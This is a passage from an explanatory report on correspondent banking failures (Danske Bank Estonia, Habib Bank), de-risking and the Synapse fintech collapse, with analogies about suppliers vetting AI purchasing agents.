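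Danske had already started looking for a replacement. It told U.S. Bank 3, where it had an established relationship, that it wanted to concentrate its payments with fewer providers, but did not mention Bank 1's concerns. Bank 3 asked Danske to confirm that the Estonian procedures met Danish standards. A Danske employee warned colleagues that Danske could not honestly do so. The head of compliance nevertheless assured them that the standards were met, in an email that also listed gaps in the branch's monitoring. He reasoned that Bank 3's screening would reject payments that Danske's did not block, although Bank 3 was relying on Danske's checks.

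In October 2013 the branch's head of anti-money-laundering filled in Bank 3's forms. He answered "yes" when asked whether the branch identified the customers it made payments for, and whether it assessed what transactions to expect from them. He also said the branch had no high-risk customers, although a year earlier he had helped write a memo about its procedures for such customers. Bank 3 opened the account that month, and Danske sent about $3.8 billion through it for non-resident customers.

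### Two years to close the business

In December 2013 a senior employee in Estonia began emailing accusations that the branch was working with shell companies and possibly breaking the law. Danske sent auditors, who confirmed within days that some customers were shell companies with false or missing information in their files. One auditor described a "fire raging". An outside firm then found 17 shortcomings, including the lack of any automated monitoring.

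Danske's management could have stopped the payments at this point. But in June 2014 the chief executive warned the board that a rapid exit might lower the price Danske could get for its Baltic business. The board supported a gradual change, and the non-resident business closed in January 2016, about two years after the whistleblower's first email. In the meantime, about $40 billion more passed through the United States.

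Bank 3 had several chances to find out. In July 2014 it met a Danske compliance executive, whose reassurances led it to cancel a planned visit to Estonia. That December it asked Danske about recent audits and regulatory reviews. An employee in Estonia drafted a frank reply, but the same executive rewrote it to make the problems look minor and left out a damning report he had just received from the Estonian regulator.

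In May 2015 the branch's relationship manager told a Bank 3 officer that the shell companies belonged to Russians who wanted to hide their ownership. The officer asked Danske to stop sending payments for any shell company. Danske did nothing for three months. Then U.S. Bank 2 decided to stop processing the branch's payments, and Danske moved them to Bank 3 without telling it. More than $200 million in non-resident payments followed.

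Danske's written answers were mostly useless to its correspondents, and often misleading. Bank 1 and Bank 3 learned far more from looking at payments and talking to the people who handled the customers. This is only one case, but it suggests that Bank 3 should have kept its appointment in Estonia. After discovering the deception, a Bank 1 employee changed the bank's procedures so that respondents had to confirm in writing that they had dropped the owner as well as the company. This closes the loophole Danske used, but Bank 1 would still rely on the respondent's word.

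### Who was penalised

Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion. The Department of Justice credited about $850 million of this for payments to Danish authorities and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to its *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. Prosecutors charged Danske with deceiving banks that had to follow American money-laundering rules, not with breaking those rules itself. Money Laundering News' *Factual Statement Is a Tale of Whistleblowing* says this was presumably because it was doubtful that the rules applied to a branch in Estonia. The questionnaires had done little to stop the money, but they gave prosecutors a written record of Danske's false answers.

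Regulators also penalised two banks that had dealt with the branch. Deutsche Bank's American subsidiary cleared more than $267 billion for Danske Estonia between 2007 and 2015, according to the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* of July 2023. This figure is higher than the $160 billion in the plea papers because it counts all the branch's customers, including Estonians. OCCRP's *Deutsche Bank Fined for Dealings with Epstein and Money Laundering Banks* quotes the New York regulator's finding that at least $150 billion came from Russia and other former Soviet states.

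Deutsche Bank had consistently rated the branch as high-risk, and its senior compliance staff raised serious concerns in 2013 and 2014. It ended the relationship in October 2015. Berthelsen (2020) reported in *Deutsche Bank eagerly took on clients dumped by JP Morgan Chase* that JPMorgan Chase had already dropped Danske by then. The Federal Reserve fined Deutsche Bank $46.2 million for its handling of the relationship. New York's Department of Financial Services had already imposed a $150 million penalty in 2020, which also covered the bank's dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and another bank, FBME. German prosecutors closed their investigation for lack of evidence, according to Willkie (2020), but fined Deutsche Bank €13.5 million for reporting suspicious activity late.

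Nordea, a Nordic bank, paid New York $35 million in 2024, partly for weak checks on its correspondent relationships, according to Winston & Strawn's *NY DFS Enters Consent Order Requiring Nordea Bank Abp to Pay $35M* (2024). Nordea did not collect specific customer information on Danske Estonia until several years into the relationship.

A correspondent can therefore be a victim of a respondent's lies and still be at fault for its own controls. Blaming the correspondent seems fair in Deutsche Bank's case, because its own staff had told it that something was wrong.

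### Habib Bank's hidden customers

In 2017 New York's Department of Financial Services brought charges against Habib Bank, the largest bank in Pakistan, over its Manhattan branch. The branch cleared dollar payments for other banks, about $287 billion in 2015. It had promised in 2006 and again in 2015 to repair its controls, and the regulator found that it had broken the rules in almost every year between.

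Almost a quarter of the branch's transactions involved Al Rajhi, the largest private bank in Saudi Arabia, which had an account at Habib's head office in Pakistan. According to Paul, Weiss' *New York DFS Pursues $630 Million Fine Against Bank* (2017), a law firm's summary of the charges, Al Rajhi's branches in Malaysia and Jordan were also sending payments through this account. So a customer in Jordan could pay in dollars through Al Rajhi's local branch, then its account in Pakistan, then Habib's New York branch. The New York branch's managers didn't know about this. Their file on Al Rajhi didn't mention it, and their monitoring software didn't catch it.

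More than 13,000 of the Manhattan branch's payment messages lacked essential information, such as who was ultimately paying and who would receive the money. The regulator alleged that in some cases someone had deliberately removed the details, including for a payment of about $107,000 to a person on the US sanctions list. Screening software couldn't match the missing names, and it sometimes missed names that were present. For example, a search for "Embassy of Pakistan" missed messages that contained "Pakistan Embassy".

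When challenged about its controls, the branch repeatedly pointed to head office's screening. The regulator concluded that this screening appeared to be "as weak as that of the Branch itself", if not weaker.

The branch also let payments through on purpose. To reduce false alarms from sanctions screening, banks often keep a list of customers they have already cleared. Habib's staff called theirs a "good guy" list, and it contained 154 entries identical to entries on the US sanctions list. As a result, the branch let more than 4,000 transactions, worth over $250 million, through without screening. The people who benefited included an identified terrorist and an international arms dealer, according to Clifford Chance's *Habib Bank to Pay $225M Fine and Close Its New York Branch* (2017).

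Some of the 154 entries may have been meant for innocent customers who shared a name with someone on the sanctions list. But an exemption that records only a name also covers the sanctioned person. An exemption should apply to a particular account and lapse when the customer's details or the sanctions list change. Habib could have found all 154 entries in seconds by having a computer compare its exemption list with the sanctions list.

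The regulator asked for up to $629.6 million. Habib's chief executive acknowledged mistakes but called this "disproportionate". Within two weeks of the charges, the bank settled for $225 million and agreed to give up its New York licence. It admitted that it had lacked an effective compliance programme and accurate records, but the more detailed allegations were never tested at a hearing.

The regulator faulted Habib for having no information about Al Rajhi's customers, and Clifford Chance objected that this blurred the limit on a correspondent's duties. The objection is fair as it applies to those customers, because FATF does not expect a correspondent to identify them. But it does not excuse the hidden nesting, because the unknown parties in Malaysia and Jordan were banks, and under FATF's guidance a correspondent should know which banks use its accounts.

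### The case for nesting

Banning nesting would be a mistake, because it could shut out small banks. The cost of checking and monitoring a foreign bank is largely fixed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a New York bank spends $50,000 a year on this for one respondent and earns $5 on each payment. The respondent would have to send 10,000 payments a year for the New York bank to break even. A savings bank that sent 1,000 would be unlikely to get its own account, but ten such banks could share one through a larger bank in their region.

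The Wolfsberg Group gives the example of a regional savings bank that serves local savings banks, and notes that such arrangements can support trade and financial inclusion. A local savings bank may be the only bank in town for a family that receives money from a relative abroad.

FATF permits nesting if the respondent discloses it. The correspondent should know where the nested banks do business and how the respondent supervises them, and should look for nested banks that the respondent has not mentioned. Payment messages should name everyone involved. Al Rajhi's branches might well have passed such a review, but the Manhattan branch never had the chance to carry one out.

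### Three checks or one

Whether a payment that passes through three banks is safer than one that passes through a single bank depends on what each bank checked and where it got its information.

Suppose the purchasing agent's operator checks the manufacturer, the payments company checks the operator, and the supplier checks the payments company. If each check is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. About one order in seven would involve at least one mistaken check. With ten checks, it would be about two in five.

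Suppose instead that all three firms check the same thing, such as whether the manufacturer authorised the order, and that any of them can refuse it. Each firm catches 95% of bad orders and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones.

| Arrangement | Bad orders accepted | Good orders refused |
|---|---|---|
| One firm checks | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Three firms check independently | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 7 |
| Three firms repeat one firm's answer | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

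Three independent checks are far better at stopping bad orders, because all three would have to fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05. But they also turn away many more honest buyers. If the payments company and the supplier accept the operator's answer, the result is the same as if only the operator had checked. The supplier may think it is in the second row of the table when it is in the third.

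These figures are only an illustration, and real checks usually fall between full independence and mere repetition. Danske's case was close to repetition. In 2012 the Estonian branch wrote a memo praising its own procedures, and Danske's head of compliance repeated many of the memo's claims to the Danish regulator without confirming them. By April 2013 the regulator had told the US authorities that Danske met its requirements. It is unclear how far the regulator relied on the memo, but an American official would have heard about Danske's controls from a respected regulator without knowing that the branch itself had supplied some of the regulator's information.

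### The same failures with a purchasing agent

A software vendor could easily give by accident the kind of false answers that Danske's employees gave on purpose. Suppose the payments company asks whether the vendor monitors its purchasing agent automatically and whether the agent can exceed its mandate. The vendor's sales manager answers "yes" and "no" based on the vendor's written policy, but the monitoring broke down in the spring. The payments company then tells the supplier that it has vetted the vendor, and the supplier accepts a $60,000 order from an agent with a limit of $20,000.

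The supplier can't inspect the vendor's software, but it can compare the vendor's statements with the orders it receives. If the vendor claims that the limit is $20,000, a single larger order shows that something is wrong. The supplier could also ask for the records behind a few randomly chosen orders, or arrange with the manufacturer to test the agent with an offer it should refuse. For large orders, it could ask the vendor to sign its answers and accept liability if they are false.

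Hidden nesting, by contrast, could occur if the vendor let a reseller use the purchasing agent and the reseller let its own customers place orders through it. Every order would carry the vendor's genuine credential, so the supplier would see one familiar buyer. A fraudster whom the supplier had blocked could come back as the reseller's customer. The supplier would then still be serving the fraudster, much as Bank 1 kept the same customer after the shell company closed its account.

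If the supplier notices that an agent that used to order for one factory now orders goods for delivery to thirty addresses, it would make sense to ask the vendor about those orders, much as a correspondent bank sends a request for information. The supplier has no right to an answer unless its contract gives it one. Banning resellers would be too harsh, since a small workshop may have no other way to use a purchasing agent. The supplier could instead accept resellers on condition that each order names the reseller and the final buyer.

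The supplier might create its own version of Habib's "good guy" list by exempting "the manufacturer's purchasing agent" from further review after fifty trouble-free orders, to save staff time. If it recorded only the agent's name, the exemption would still apply after the vendor replaced the model or let a reseller use the agent, and perhaps even to a stranger's agent with the same name. The supplier should tie the exemption to a particular operator, principal and spending limit, give it an expiry date, and keep checking every order against its list of blocked buyers.

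## The withdrawal of correspondent banks from risky customers

A New York bank that fears another case like Danske's can watch its respondents more closely or stop serving some of them. Many correspondents now serve fewer respondents. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023) reports that the number of correspondent relationships worldwide fell by about 30% between 2011 and 2022, although the number of payments rose by 61% and their value by 37%.

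The underlying figures come from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a committee of central banks hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). CPMI (2023) counted the banks that exchanged payment messages over SWIFT for each pair of countries, so a bank that serves several countries is counted several times. The table shows how many foreign banks received payments from each region.

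| Region sending payments | Change, 2011–22 | Change for dollar payments | Number left in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanesia (Fiji, Papua New Guinea and neighbours) | −62.6% | −76.0% | 564 |
| Polynesia | −54.0% | −65.5% | 292 |
| Caribbean | −52.1% | −50.7% | 1,596 |
| South America | −50.5% | −53.8% | 2,330 |
| Southern Asia | −38.4% | −48.0% | 3,100 |
| Western Europe | −31.4% | −37.6% | 22,116 |
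| Eastern Asia | −23.7% | −29.5% | 11,065 |
| Northern America | −19.4% | −19.1% | 8,709 |

The series stops there because CPMI had promised to publish it only until 2023. In October 2025, a BIS official was still using the 2022 figures (Smets 2025, *Cross-border payments*).

A country can lose most of its correspondent relationships and still be able to make foreign payments. Of the seven Pacific countries that the Reserve Bank of Australia examined, Timor-Leste and Fiji lost the largest shares of their relationships, 78% and 66%, but neither seemed to be under much pressure. Most banks in Fiji belong to large foreign groups and can make payments through their parent companies. Tonga lost the smallest share, 49%, yet two of its small banks had recently lost their dollar accounts. All seven countries could still make payments abroad, though anecdotal evidence suggested that the remaining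 relationships cost more and came with more restrictions.

The U.S. Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2023) lists the three groups that have the most trouble keeping accounts: small banks abroad, small and medium-sized money-transfer firms, and charities that work in high-risk countries. All three send money across borders, which banks consider risky, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) points out. The BIS series counts only banks, so it can't show how many charities or money-transfer firms have lost accounts.

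### When an honest customer is not worth keeping

A correspondent makes money on a respondent only if its income from the payments exceeds the cost of the checks plus the expected penalty, which is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. In the previous section's invented example, checks cost $50,000 a year and each payment earns $5. If the correspondent also estimates a 1-in-2,000 chance each year that a respondent will cause it to incur a $20 million penalty, the expected penalty is $10,000 a year, and the respondent must send 12,000 payments a year for the correspondent to break even. If the penalty rises to $100 million, the expected penalty becomes $50,000 a year and the break-even point rises to 20,000 payments.

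| Respondent (invented figures) | Payments a year | Income | Profit when the penalty is $20 million | Profit when the penalty is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 200,000 | $1,000,000 | $940,000 | $900,000 |
| Medium bank | 15,000 | $75,000 | $15,000 | −$25,000 |
| Small bank | 1,000 | $5,000 | −$55,000 | −$95,000 |

When penalties rise, the correspondent drops the medium bank, even if that bank is honest and has changed nothing. The correspondent can't observe honesty, so it assumes the bank is as likely to be dishonest as others of its kind. If it knew the bank was honest, it would expect no penalty and earn $25,000 a year.

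The correspondent would still drop the small bank if the bank could prove it was honest. Even with no expected penalty, the correspondent would lose $45,000 a year on it, because staff would still have to read its questionnaire, study its owners and find out how well its regulator supervises it. This work costs $50 per payment for the small bank and 25 cents for the large one. *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking*, an article in the trade-finance publication TXF, reports that checking a small bank can cost as much as checking a large one, or more.

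The correspondent could charge more instead of closing the account, but to break even on the small bank at the lower penalty, it would need $60 a payment, or 30% of a $200 transfer from a migrant worker to their family. Smets puts the average cost of sending $200 abroad in early 2025 at 6.5%.

Penalties rose sharply. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) reports that in June 2014 the United States fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for breaching sanctions, more than four times the previous record. A correspondent also risks a fine if it keeps a bad respondent, but loses only fees if it drops a good one. Reports of suspicious activity show a similar imbalance. American firms file more than four million a year, and no regulator has ever penalised one for filing too many, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

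### Regulation or low profit

Bankers often blame regulation for the closures. The US Treasury concluded that profitability was the main factor. *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, a commentary by the law firm Davis Polk, criticised this conclusion for playing down the government's role. The two explanations overlap, because the cost of checks and the fear of penalties help make a customer unprofitable. Rosenberg (2023) acknowledged this when she presented the Treasury's findings in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*.

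In 2019 Borchert and colleagues surveyed 91 respondent banks in 28 countries, mostly in eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union and north Africa, and asked those that had lost correspondents why. The most common explanation, given by 37%, was that the business was too small to justify the extra checks. Another 32% blamed stricter enforcement of money-laundering rules, and only 3% cited weaker demand from their own customers. However, these banks were describing other banks' motives and had little reason to mention weaknesses in their own controls.

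A 2015 World Bank survey of banks and their regulators has similar limits. It collected opinions, so it can't establish how much each factor contributed to the decline in correspondent banking, and most of that decline came after 2015. The Reserve Bank of Australia draws on the survey, among other sources, to describe the countries that lost the most correspondent banks. They tend to be small, to have a reputation for weak controls or offshore finance, or to depend on payments that banks regard as risky, such as remittances.

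Payments increased in both number and value, so falling demand can't explain the decline in correspondent relationships. Fear of lax foreign supervision can't explain all of it either, because even Northern America lost 19% of its relationships. Banks everywhere seem to have been simplifying their operations and concentrating payments with fewer partners, and stricter enforcement probably accelerated this. Borchert and colleagues show that the concentration of correspondents within country pairs was stable until 2014 and then rose steadily. It seems likely that enforcement made many barely profitable relationships unprofitable, and that small countries had more of these.

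### What exporters lost

Borchert and colleagues also measured what happened to companies when their local banks lost correspondents. They interviewed or surveyed 23 banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey, and linked the banks' branches to exporters in the same towns. They compared exporters in towns where at least one branch had lost a correspondent with exporters in towns where none had yet, matching each affected company with a counterpart in the same country and industry that had similar exports, assets and productivity. The matched sample covered 23,751 companies between 2011 and 2020.

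Exporters in affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss, and 35.2 points less likely four years later. Their export revenue was 53% lower after two years. They made up some of this by selling more at home, but their total sales fell, and after four years they employed 11.8% fewer people than similar companies elsewhere.

These effects are surprisingly large, especially because they cover every exporter in a town, including customers of unaffected banks. IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), by two of the same researchers, estimates the effect on companies whose own main bank had lost a correspondent. After four years, those companies were 19.8 points less likely to export, and their export revenue was 57% lower. One would expect a bank's own customers to suffer more than the average exporter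 in town, so the drop from the earlier 35.2 points to 19.8 suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the method. One of the two statistical methods in the 2023 version also showed small differences between the groups before any correspondent left.

The direction of the effect is more certain. Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues found the same pattern in trade data from 17 countries. Exports grew 8 percentage points more slowly in countries that lost many correspondents than in those that lost few or none. Small and young companies suffered most. The latest version of their paper, *Broken Relationships*, which the *Review of Financial Studies* has accepted, adds that some companies closed.

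The research does not establish whether the correspondents were wrong to leave. Some of the banks they dropped may have had poor controls, and closing accounts may prevent some crime, which export figures don't measure. But most of the exporters were presumably honest, and they had no say in how their banks checked customers.

### Whether the payments move out of sight

Many opponents of de-risking, including Rosenberg, share FATF's fear that it defeats its own purpose by pushing payments into unregulated channels. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020) studied the decline in correspondent banks up to 2018 in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*. They warned that the decline could push people into "unregulated channels", according to Central Banking's *BIS research finds 20% drop in active correspondent banks*.

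There is little direct evidence that payments moved to informal channels in the Pacific, where correspondents withdrew fastest. The Reserve Bank of Australia mentions three possible substitutes: cryptocurrency, cash carried across borders, and *hawala*, an informal system in which brokers pay out money for one another on trust. It found only anecdotal reports of money-transfer firms moving cash. Recorded remittances to the region grew and slowly became cheaper to send. This evidence doesn't rule out a shift, because informal payments leave few records, but it does count against a large one.

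Some payments simply stop. An exporter in Croatia that gives up its foreign customers has not moved its payments anywhere.

There is better evidence that payments take longer routes through other banks. In *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, Matvos and Neiman (2026) tracked banks' correspondents between 2021 and 2025, when Western governments imposed sanctions on many banks in Russia and elsewhere. Among sanctioned banks that reported any correspondents, the share with one for dollars fell from 87% to 28%, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The true share may be higher, because sanctioned banks have good reason not to disclose their remaining correspondents. Those that kept access to dollars typically needed about a third more steps between banks to reach their main trading partners.

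Unsanctioned banks in Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia also lost Western correspondents, which is closer to ordinary de-risking. They turned to other currencies, particularly the Chinese yuan. In 2021 the dollar or the euro offered the shortest route from banks in Belarus to more than 80% of foreign institutions. By 2025 that share had fallen to less than half, and the yuan offered the shortest route to about 20%. Outside the four countries, the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point.

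Banks still handle these payments and can keep records of them. But a payment in yuan may never pass through New York, where an American bank could question it, and each extra bank in a dollar chain puts the correspondent further from the original customer. The evidence therefore supports the claim about hidden channels fairly well if "hidden channels" means longer chains and other countries' banks, but poorly if it means payments in cash.

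### Attempts to keep the accounts open

Regulators first tried to reassure banks, as in FATF's 2016 guidance on the limits of a correspondent's duties. But every region in the BIS data still lost correspondents in every year from 2017 to 2022. The guidance might have slowed the decline.

Correspondents could also share the checks. Suppose ten correspondents each spend $50,000 a year checking the same respondent, and a shared service could do $40,000 of that work once for all of them. Each would then pay $4,000 for the service and $10,000 for its own remaining checks. Including the $10,000 expected penalty from the earlier example, the break-even point would fall from 12,000 payments to 4,800. This would help many medium-sized banks, but still not the one that sends 1,000 payments. However, a mistake by the shared service would mislead all ten correspondents.

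Pacific central banks began exploring a regional service for electronic customer checks in 2020. In June 2022 they chose to prioritise separate national systems, which may be easier to build but give up some of the savings of a regional one. The Asian Development Bank has supported a pilot of online checks in Samoa, according to Islands Business (2023). The BIS is testing a more ambitious design, Project Mandala, in which the sender's bank checks a payment against all the relevant rules and attaches a proof that the other banks can verify. Smets reported that by October 2025 the BIS had tested this for sanctions screening and for controls on capital flows.

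The US Treasury published its first strategy on de-risking in April 2023. Its recommendations included more consistent supervision, longer notice before banks close the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms, and help for foreign regulators. The Treasury did not expect any single recommendation to be "transformative on its own". The BIS series ends in 2022, so it can't show whether the strategy helped.

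Governments can also pay to keep banks from withdrawing. In July 2024, Jackson and Jose reported for Reuters in *Australia pledges more funds for Pacific banking amid China interest* that Australia had promised more money to support banking in the Pacific. A subsidy directly addresses the small bank's problem in the example, where nobody can earn enough from it to cover the cost of the checks. Taxpayers may not keep covering the gap, although Australia has a strategic reason to do so because China is seeking more influence in the region.

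The most recent American measures respond instead to complaints that banks were closing accounts because of customers' politics or religion. President Trump issued an executive order on "fair banking" in 2025. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation followed with a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). The rule bars both agencies from criticising a bank for reputation risk, the danger that a customer will give it a bad name. It also bars them from pressing banks to close accounts because of customers' views or "politically disfavored but lawful business activities" (OCC, 2026). The Federal Reserve proposed similar limits in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

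This rule restrains regulators but does not require banks to keep any customer. It may help a lawful but unpopular American business whose bank feared criticism from its examiners. It will probably do little for a savings bank in Tonga, because it reduces neither the cost of checking it nor the penalty for missing a money launderer.

### Who would be left out if agents needed certificates

Suppose suppliers began to require independent certification of every purchasing agent, at $20,000 per certificate. A software vendor with 10,000 customers would pay $2 per customer, while a developer with 40 customers would pay $500. If the certificate lapsed whenever the underlying model changed, four updates a year would raise the small developer's cost to $2,000 per customer each year. That cost would give its customers a reason to leave, even if its agent were safer than the large vendor's.

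Users of open-source agents, whose code anyone can download and alter, could be worse off. A workshop that runs such an agent on its own computer is the operator, so it has no vendor to spread the cost across other customers. Even if the original developers paid for a certificate, it might not cover the workshop's copy once the workshop changed the agent's instructions or connected it to a new tool.

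Some people would fail vetting for a reason unrelated to the agent. A refugee without a passport could use the best-known agent on the market and still be unable to prove who its principal was. A cheaper certificate would not help the refugee, just as proof of honesty would not help the small bank in the earlier example. Suppliers would have to accept other evidence of identity.

Those left out might still buy through someone else. The refugee might ask a friend to order through the friend's agent, and the workshop might use a reseller. Each would then be an obscured principal, a buyer hidden behind someone else's certified agent. The supplier can make this less likely by asking for a certificate only when a bad order could lose it more money than the check costs.

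## The collapse of Synapse and the customers between the firms

Customers of many American finance apps depend on an intermediary's records to show which money is theirs. Most of these apps are not banks, so they pass deposits on to banks. Yotta, an app that let savers win cash prizes, did this through Synapse Financial Technologies, a Californian software company. After Synapse went bankrupt in April 2024, its records showed that customers of Yotta and other apps were still owed about $265 million, but the banks had about $180 million.

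### Who held the money and who kept the records

Synapse started in 2014 and connected about 100 apps to four banks: Evolve, Lineage, AMG and American Bank (McWilliams, 2024, *Amended Chapter 11 Trustee's Initial Status Report*). Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), took charge of Synapse as its court-appointed trustee.

The banks held most of the money in pooled accounts in the name of Synapse or its subsidiary, "for the benefit of" the apps' customers. A bank could see how much was in the pool, but it needed Synapse's ledger to tell how much belonged to each person. As with nested accounts in correspondent banking, the bank could not see its customer's own customers.

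Until mid-2023 the chain was fairly simple. The customer signed up with an app, the app had a contract with Synapse, and Synapse had one with Evolve. Synapse also gave each new customer a deposit agreement on Evolve's behalf, so the customer had a direct claim on a bank.

Synapse then offered the apps a new programme, which it marketed as a way to get more deposit insurance by spreading money over several banks. Synapse opened accounts for customers of the apps that joined at its subsidiary, Synapse Brokerage, which placed their money with AMG and other banks. Evolve still received these customers' wages and handled their card payments, and Lineage sent their transfers.

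| Firm | Its role after the change | Contract with the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Yotta and other apps | Dealt with customers and showed them their balances | Yes |
| Synapse and its brokerage | Kept the ledger and told the banks where to send money | Yes, through the brokerage |
| AMG | Held pooled money and made some transfers | None, according to AMG |
| Evolve | Received wages, handled card payments and held money for customers who had not moved | Yes, for those who had not moved |
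| Lineage | Made transfers and held some pooled money | None, according to Lineage |

Suppose a nurse's wages of $2,000 arrive at Evolve and Synapse moves them to AMG. She then spends $500 with her card. Evolve pays the shop, so Synapse should tell AMG to send Evolve $500 and should reduce the nurse's balance to $1,500. If AMG never sends the money, Evolve has $500 too little and AMG has $500 too much, but their combined holdings still match her balance. If Synapse fails to reduce her balance, the ledger shows $500 more than the two banks hold together.

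*Reconciliation* means comparing the ledger with the banks' balances and tracing each difference to a transaction. Because several banks were involved in one customer's payments, no bank could do this alone.

### The freeze

The money was missing before Synapse went bankrupt. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, later sued the company. According to its *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025), Synapse and Evolve both knew by September 2023 that Evolve was holding tens of millions of dollars less than it should have been. They blamed each other. Lineage told McWilliams that it discovered that autumn that Synapse had put about $60 million of customers' money into a reserve account that secured Synapse's own obligations to Lineage. Lineage moved the money into an account for the customers and ended its contract with Synapse in March 2024.

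Synapse Brokerage moved about $650 million from Evolve to AMG and other banks. Moving money out of a pool that is already short can leave the remaining customers with a larger share of the loss. If a pool owes customers $100 but holds $90, and customers owed $80 are moved out with their full balances, $10 is left to cover the $20 owed to the rest. McWilliams reported in June 2024 that nobody yet knew whether transfers had shifted the shortfall between banks in this way.

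Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024 and planned to sell its business for $9.7 million. The buyer insisted that Synapse and Evolve first settle their dispute and cover the shortfall at Evolve. They couldn't, and by 9 May the buyer was no longer willing to go ahead. On 11 May Evolve lost access to Synapse's online dashboard, which showed customers' balances. Synapse had also stopped sending it daily ledger reports. Evolve froze every account, and Lineage did the same. Customers could not use their cards, withdraw money or receive their wages.

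The court appointed McWilliams on 24 May, the day Synapse dismissed its last employees because it couldn't pay them. Evolve said the ledger was hard to interpret without people who knew the system. Outside accountants wanted more than the bankrupt company could afford, so the banks began comparing records among themselves. They didn't know whether Synapse had reassigned customers' money between banks in its final days, or why the ledger showed accounts with negative balances at some banks but not others. American Bank held only $43,339.67 for customers but said the other banks owed it about $2.3 million for card payments.

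AMG used a quicker method, asking the apps to check Synapse's figures against their own records. The apps' records could show what a customer was owed but not where the missing money had gone. By early June, nearly all the apps had confirmed the balances. AMG had started paying customers in May. Evolve and Lineage started in June, but some customers waited more than eight months.

Estimates of the number of people affected range from "tens of thousands" (*Notice to California Yotta Customers*, 2026, from DFPI, California's financial regulator) to more than 100,000 (CeFPro Connect, a risk-management site). Some told the CFPB that they couldn't buy food or pay their rent. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Payments to Synapse Victims Clouded by Questions Over Fund* (2025) describes a man who put about $53,000 into Yotta in 2023, when his wife had a health emergency, and could not withdraw it.

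By June 2025 the banks had paid out most of the $219 million they had held, but $65 million to $95 million still appeared to be missing, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*. McWilliams had no money to find out exactly how much was missing, or why. In November the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California's *Order Approving Dismissal of the Chapter 11 Case and Granting Related Relief* (2025) dismissed the case and authorised her to destroy the remaining records. The cause may therefore never be known, unless investigators with their own copies of the data find it.

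### Why deposit insurance did not pay

The FDIC pays depositors, normally up to $250,000 each, when an insured bank fails. Synapse's failure did not trigger this insurance because Synapse was not a bank, and none of the four banks failed.

Pooling did not rule out deposit insurance for each customer. Hill (2024) explains in *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* that the FDIC has always calculated cover for the people who own the money, whoever's name is on the account. If AMG had failed, each customer with money in its pool could have had separate cover, provided someone could show how much each owned. But the insurance covers money on deposit at the failed bank, so it would not have covered a balance that existed only in Synapse's ledger.

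Few customers could have been expected to understand this. The FDIC said companies had often advertised the money as FDIC insured, according to Reg Report's *Proposal would require better recordkeeping on certain fintech deposits in insured banks* (2024). *The 'FDIC illusion'* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that consumers were still confused about which companies the insurance covers.

### Whose job it was

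Each bank gave McWilliams a reason the problem belonged to someone else. Evolve said it could reconcile the older accounts but not those of Synapse Brokerage, for which it only processed payments. It also said it had no authority to decide how to divide money among the brokerage's customers. AMG said the brokerage was the official custodian and had recorded all the customers' transactions. Lineage said it had never had agreements with customers and wanted to send the money to AMG and a company affiliated with American Bank.

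Each bank's position had some basis, because each had agreed to do only part of the work. But most of the pool Lineage held belonged to people it said were not its customers. Evolve's position is harder to defend if the CFPB is right that Evolve had known about a large deficit for eight months before the freeze. Only Synapse was responsible for tracking the money across all the banks, and it had no staff or cash.

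### The regulators' response

The CFPB accused Synapse of failing to keep adequate records of where customers' money was. In September 2025 the two sides agreed to a judgment in which Synapse neither admitted nor denied the accusation and accepted a one-dollar penalty (*Stipulated Final Judgment and Order*, 2025). The penalty allowed the CFPB to compensate customers from its Civil Penalty Fund, which holds the penalties companies have paid in all CFPB cases.

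In November 2025 the CFPB set aside $46,248,291 from its Civil Penalty Fund for consumers. McWilliams had estimated the shortfall at $60 million to $90 million, according to the CFPB's complaint, so this would cover 51% to 77% of it. Consumers may still recover most of their losses, because some of the missing money belonged to businesses, which the judgment doesn't cover. The size of the fund may have limited the award, since it had only $47.3 million available that September, according to the CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026).

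By May 2026 the CFPB had not begun to accept claims, according to DFPI. Fintech Business Weekly, a newsletter, calculated that past cases took an average of 682 days from judgment to first payment, which would put the first payment in this case in late July 2027. Almost all of the compensation will come from companies that had nothing to do with Synapse.

Regulators have also acted against other firms in the chain. California fined Yotta $1 million in May 2026, which Banking Dive reports was the app's first fine from a regulator. In June 2024, the Federal Reserve ordered Evolve to better manage the risks of its partnerships with apps, though it said the order was independent of the Synapse bankruptcy. Lineage agreed to a consent order with the FDIC in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026).

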